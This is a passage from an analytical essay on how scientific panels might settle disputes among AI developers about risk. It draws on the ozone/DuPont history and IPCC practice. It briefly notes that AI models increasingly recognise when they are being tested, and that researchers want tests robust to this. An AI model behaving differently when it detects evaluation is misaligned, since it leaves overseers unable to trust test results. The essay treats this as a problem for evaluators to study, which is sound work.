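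More than 30 people write the report. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers consider all the comments but decide for themselves which to accept. The writers hold differing views. They include Bommasani and Casper, who disagree over how much proof governments should wait for, and Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology.

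Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI are not listed as reviewers. The list of countries that nominated panel members includes China but not the United States, where most of the frontier developers in this dispute are based.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), written for the first edition, sets out the rules for handling disagreement. The chair tries to bring the advisory panel to a consensus and makes the final decision if that fails. Panel members who still disagree can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a web notice last updated in July 2025, keeps this provision, which covers panel members but does not mention companies. If Meta thought a chapter exaggerated a danger, it could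 tell the writers, but readers might never learn that it had objected.

### What the 2026 edition treats as settled

| Subject | What the report treats as established | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Fast gains in mathematics, coding and autonomous work, alongside failures at some simple tasks | Whether progress up to 2030 will stall, continue or speed up sharply |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI, and one AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software in a competition | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
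| Biological weapons | Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions | How far the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still stops attackers |
| Loss of control | Existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, but models increasingly recognised tests | Whether tests before release are missing dangerous abilities |
| Jobs | No effect yet on overall employment | How many jobs AI will eventually replace |

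Zuckerberg and Amodei could both accept nearly everything in the middle column. Much of their dispute is in the right-hand column, especially over whether attackers or defenders gain more. The report helps them mainly by separating these columns. An executive who claims that science has already shown defenders will win, or lose, contradicts a report their own company reviewed.

A yearly report can quickly become outdated. Two months after this edition appeared, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of AISI's simulated network attacks. Three months after that, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose the wrong measures if they act early or act too late if they wait.

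### The Singapore Consensus and the United Nations panel

The Singapore Consensus lists priorities for research. Singapore's government convened researchers in May 2026, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the result in July. Developers took a larger part in it than in the International AI Safety Report. The contributors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and the steering committee includes Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, the association of AI companies that helped pay for the laboratory trial with novices.

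These rivals agreed on some specific priorities. They want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, secure access for independent testers, and studies of biological uplift linked to practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. They also want clear "red lines" for abilities that could undermine human control. They did not say where the thresholds or red lines should be. Agreement on research is easier because, according to the document, sharing such work gives up little competitive advantage, and because an employee's name on the list does not commit the employer to anything. Still, a company will find it harder to dismiss an answer as irrelevant if its staff helped choose the question.

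The United Nations panel has the widest membership and the weakest connection to the developers. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations. The United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate", Newsday reported. The members come from universities, private companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara, but they serve as individuals and promise to take no instructions from anyone.

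The panel had about three months to write its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report finds that developers set their own risk thresholds without outside verification, and that government experts mostly see whatever test data the developers choose to share. It also lists questions the panel could not answer confidently, including how much AI raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. The report represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point, but readers can't tell from it who disagreed with what. It lists members by country and not by employer, so readers have to look elsewhere to find out which of them work for AI companies.

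The General Assembly also confined the panel to non-military uses of AI, which excludes much of the developers' argument about American leadership and China. The panel's figures also go out of date quickly. Its July report cites a study that found the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months, and by November METR's estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months. The panel plans to publish thematic briefs between its annual reports, which may help keep its figures current.

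Agreement among the three documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people worked on them. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Casper helped write two of the three documents. Two of the UN panel's members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which the UN report cites several times. An executive who distrusts Bengio's judgement has little reason to treat them as three separate opinions.

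### What changed DuPont's mind about ozone

In one well-documented case, DuPont resisted limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, and then gave way just after a scientific panel reported. In 1974 two chemists had proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making them if they proved to be a threat to health. Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's money in the air* recounts that the company also paid for academic research through an industry association.

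Governments acted before they had proof. The *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* records that American regulators began to phase out CFCs in spray cans in the mid-1970s, while the theory was still in dispute. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production by about half over the next decade.

DuPont still opposed going further. In February 1988 three American senators asked the company to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. *Du Pont*, a case study by a campaign group hostile to the company, quotes his letter, in which he stood by the promise of 1975 but wrote that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists that NASA had organised, announced that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by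 1.7 to 3%. According to the timeline in *Additional Dates of Interest*, DuPont reversed its position about three weeks after Heckert's refusal and decided to stop making CFCs altogether.

The timing is the best evidence that science changed DuPont's position. Heckert had given the state of the evidence as his reason for refusing, and the evidence then changed. The availability of substitutes cannot explain why DuPont acted in March rather than February. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported after the announcement that, according to company officials, alternatives for the main uses were at least five years away.

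But DuPont had kept producing CFCs even after an expedition to Antarctica concluded in October 1987 that chlorine chemicals were the main cause of the ozone loss there. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests under the threat of regulation at home. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international ban would create a market for more profitable replacements. Observers thought DuPont was ahead in developing them, though it had strong competitors. The Senate also ratified the Montreal Protocol that March, so the company had good reason to expect stricter rules whatever it did.

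The two explanations fit together if we treat DuPont's decision as a comparison of costs. Suppose that stopping would have cost the company $10 billion with no substitute in prospect and $2 billion with one, and that it expected to be held responsible for $20 billion of harm if CFCs were dangerous. It would then have stopped only if it put the probability of danger above 50% without a substitute, or above 10% with one. A report that raised DuPont's estimate from 5% to 30% would have changed its decision only if a substitute was in prospect. With these invented numbers, neither the science nor the substitute would have been enough alone. We don't know the real sums, but the record seems to fit this account better than either explanation by itself.

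DuPont's next change of course also coincided with both new science and the threat of regulation. In January 1990 the company testified that moving the phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects such industry predictions. In October 1991 it chose 1996 as its own date for ending CFC production. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) attributes the change to new United Nations findings that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected. At the same time, the head of the American environmental regulator was warning that the government might move its own deadline forward. DuPont had also had nearly two more years to work on substitutes. At the very least, its statement about costs was a poor guide to what it could do. A panel that examines only the danger,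 and accepts a company's word on what a precaution would cost, has checked only half of what is needed to decide whether the precaution is worthwhile.

AI developers are in a harder position than DuPont was. A company that stops building more capable models has no replacement product to sell to the same customers, unless a slower or better-guarded model counts as one. The ozone scientists could also check a single physical quantity with several kinds of instrument, whereas the most important claims about AI concern models that nobody has built yet.

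### When more research prolongs a dispute

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls a shared, scientific picture of AI an important first step towards collective action. Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, disputed the idea that such a picture comes before action. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), he argued that research can prolong a controversy rooted in values.

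Sarewitz argued that different disciplines study different sides of a complicated problem, and each produces sound results. Geneticists and ecologists, for example, can both be right about a genetically modified crop while emphasizing different things. People on each side of a political dispute can then pick the results that suit them. More research gives both sides more to pick from and exposes new uncertainties, which anyone who prefers to wait can cite. Meanwhile, nobody discusses the values that divide them. He concluded that people should first argue openly about those values and settle on a goal, and that science would then help them reach it.

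The dispute over AI already has some of these features. Supporters of wide access to powerful models can point to the thousand flaws that the Linux project repaired in a month, while opponents can point to the rise in AI-assisted attacks that British officials reported three weeks later. Both facts are true, and a panel that confirmed them would give each side an official source to quote.

Sarewitz's argument holds only where values are the root of the dispute, and people often cannot tell whether they are until everyone has the same facts. In the podcast debates that Koçak and colleagues analysed, values accounted for only about a ninth of the root disagreements over existential risk. The ozone case also shows that research can discredit a position as well as support one. After March 1988, DuPont could no longer tell senators that the evidence did not justify large cuts.

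A defender of Sarewitz could answer that ozone was an easy case, because nobody wanted to lose the ozone layer and replacements for CFCs were coming. That objection is fair, and it suggests giving a panel questions whose answers would change what somebody does. A panel would be well suited to finding out how long hospitals take to repair a flaw after someone finds it, but not to deciding whether a monopoly on AI is worse than a dangerous capability in everyone's hands.

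### What went wrong in climate assessment

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988, has more experience of this work than any other body. The UK government said that the IPCC and similar initiatives inspired the principles behind the International AI Safety Report. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), IPCC authors reach agreement by discussing a disputed point repeatedly, without voting. If they still differ, the report can describe the competing interpretations. They also express uncertainty in phrases with fixed meanings. In an IPCC report, "very unlikely" means a probability of 10% or less, whereas readers have to guess what probability Anthropic means when it uses the same words about hidden misalignment.

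Governments have put pressure on the summary for policymakers, the part of each report that most people read. Their delegates approve it line by line. In Berlin in April 2014, they removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income, which some delegates feared would affect the coming treaty negotiations. The graphs stayed in the full report.

Scientists also put pressure on themselves. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", mainly because professional norms of restraint and dispassion lead them to demand stronger evidence for dramatic findings. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, which the authors thought was too poorly understood to quantify. The report stated the omission,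 but many readers took 59 centimetres for the worst case. The 2013 report gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres. The 2007 assessment also erred in the other direction by stating that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, and the embarrassment helped bring about an outside review of the IPCC in 2010.

A panel on AI could understate extreme risks by summarising its members' opinions badly. Suppose eight experts put the chance of some disaster at 1% and two put it at 30%. The median is 1% and the mean is 6.8%. A government that would act at 5% will act if it sees the mean but not if it sees only the median. It would do better to see all ten estimates, with the reasons the two experts gave for their higher ones.

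Neither of the two main AI assessments gives governments a line-by-line veto. Under the 2024 rules, the chair of the International AI Safety Report makes the final decisions about its text, which protects it from diplomats but makes it depend heavily on one person. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that the UN panel seek political support through a process closer to the one used for climate reports. An advisory council could change a report's wording if two-thirds of its members approved each amendment, and the report would include notes of dissent. The American vote against the panel shows that political support matters, but a power to edit probably would not have won American support, since the United States objected to the UN doing this work at all.

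### Three proposals for AI

Bommasani thinks the International AI Safety Report gathers evidence well but that no institution brings AI researchers to a consensus on what that evidence means for policy. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take on the task. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, so it could consult far more scientists than a panel of 40 can. But the conference depends heavily on money from AI companies, whose employees attend in large numbers and help to run it. Bommasani acknowledges these conflicts of interest and thinks rules like those for reviewing papers can manage them. Those rules stop reviewers from judging their colleagues' papers, but they would do less about an interest in light regulation shared by much of the membership. Expertise in machine learning also doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a novice could grow a virus.

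Hassabis's standards body could test the models itself, which neither a conference nor the existing panels can do. Reviews of published research come too late for a decision about next month's release. The drawback is that the industry would pay for the body. The risk is greatest if each company can choose its own examiner, since an examiner that fails a model may lose the customer. Charging every developer a compulsory fee, whatever its results, would weaken that pressure, but developers as a group could still push for standards easy enough for all of them to pass.

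The Frontier Model Forum already runs a system for sharing information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. In March 2025 its members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share this information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that the first year led to concrete improvements in safety, but it gives no examples.

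Information sharing through the Forum comes close to shared evidence, because the companies that disagree see the same material. But members may use what they learn only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, tests and internal policies, and these do not include arguing publicly that a rival should slow down. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members, and outsiders cannot see what members share. The Forum defends some of this secrecy by arguing that companies would share less if sharing a finding obliged them to report it to a regulator. That is probably true of minor faults and early warnings, but it is a weaker argument for keeping serious results from an independent panel that could protect trade secrets.

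### What a useful panel would do

DuPont's promise of 1975 let the company decide for itself what counted as a threat to health, so both its refusal to stop in early March 1988 and its agreement to stop at the end of that month were consistent with the promise. Before any test, a panel on AI should ask each developer which results would make it delay a model and which would make it relax a safeguard, and then publish the answers. These are the company's cruxes, in the sense the forecasters used. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) discusses a similar idea from the researcher Luca Righetti, who suggests starting from a result that would clearly persuade policymakers and designing the test backwards from it. It contrasts his approach with that of Miotti and Wasil, who think developers should have to supply evidence of safety. Asking for both kinds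 of result would show where each company places the burden of proof.

A developer could cheat by naming only results that it was sure would never occur, so the panel should also ask how probable the developer thinks each result is. A developer that gives a 0.1% chance to every result that would make it stop has shown that it does not expect any test to change its plans.

The panel should also run the same tests on every developer's models, with the same computing budget and the same access. METR avoided comparing the four companies in its report, and AISI has so far run its hardest network test only on OpenAI's models. Without common tests, an executive can always attribute a rival's good or bad result to a different method. A panel would need the developers' consent or legal authority to run common tests, and the existing panels have neither.

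Preparing for one official set of tests could also lead every company to overlook the same danger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, found no consensus on the best way to model the risks of AI. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident by breaking it down into failures of pumps, valves and operators, because they know most of the ways those fail. Nobody has a comparable list of failures for a general-purpose AI system. The panel could reduce the risk that companies all miss the same danger by using several methods, replacing some tests each year and letting companies run their own as well.

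When members disagree, the panel should print the minority's view beside the majority's, with its reasons and probabilities. The International AI Safety Report's rules allow for notes of dissent, but a bare note that someone disagrees helps readers little. A company that wants to delay action could quote one dissenter as proof that the science is unsettled, much as tobacco companies used calls for more research. This would be harder if the panel also stated how many members held each view and what evidence would change their minds. Hiding the disagreement would be worse, because a dissenter who later went to the newspapers would damage trust in the panel's other findings.

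Finally, the panel should publish its findings separately from any threshold it recommends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a case in which countries agree to limit AI and ask a council of experts when to relax the limit. A country might reject the council's verdict because it cared more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or because it was more or less cautious than the experts. Finke suggests that the council could instead judge narrower questions that the countries had chosen beforehand. The same applies to companies. Meta could accept a panel's measurement of biological uplift while rejecting its advice on release, but if both came as a single verdict of "unsafe", Meta would have to reject the measurement as well.

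The separation will never be complete, because inductive risk also affects how testers score borderline results. But if the panel publishes its scoring rule and the reasons for it, a developer that disputes a finding will have to say which results it would have scored differently.
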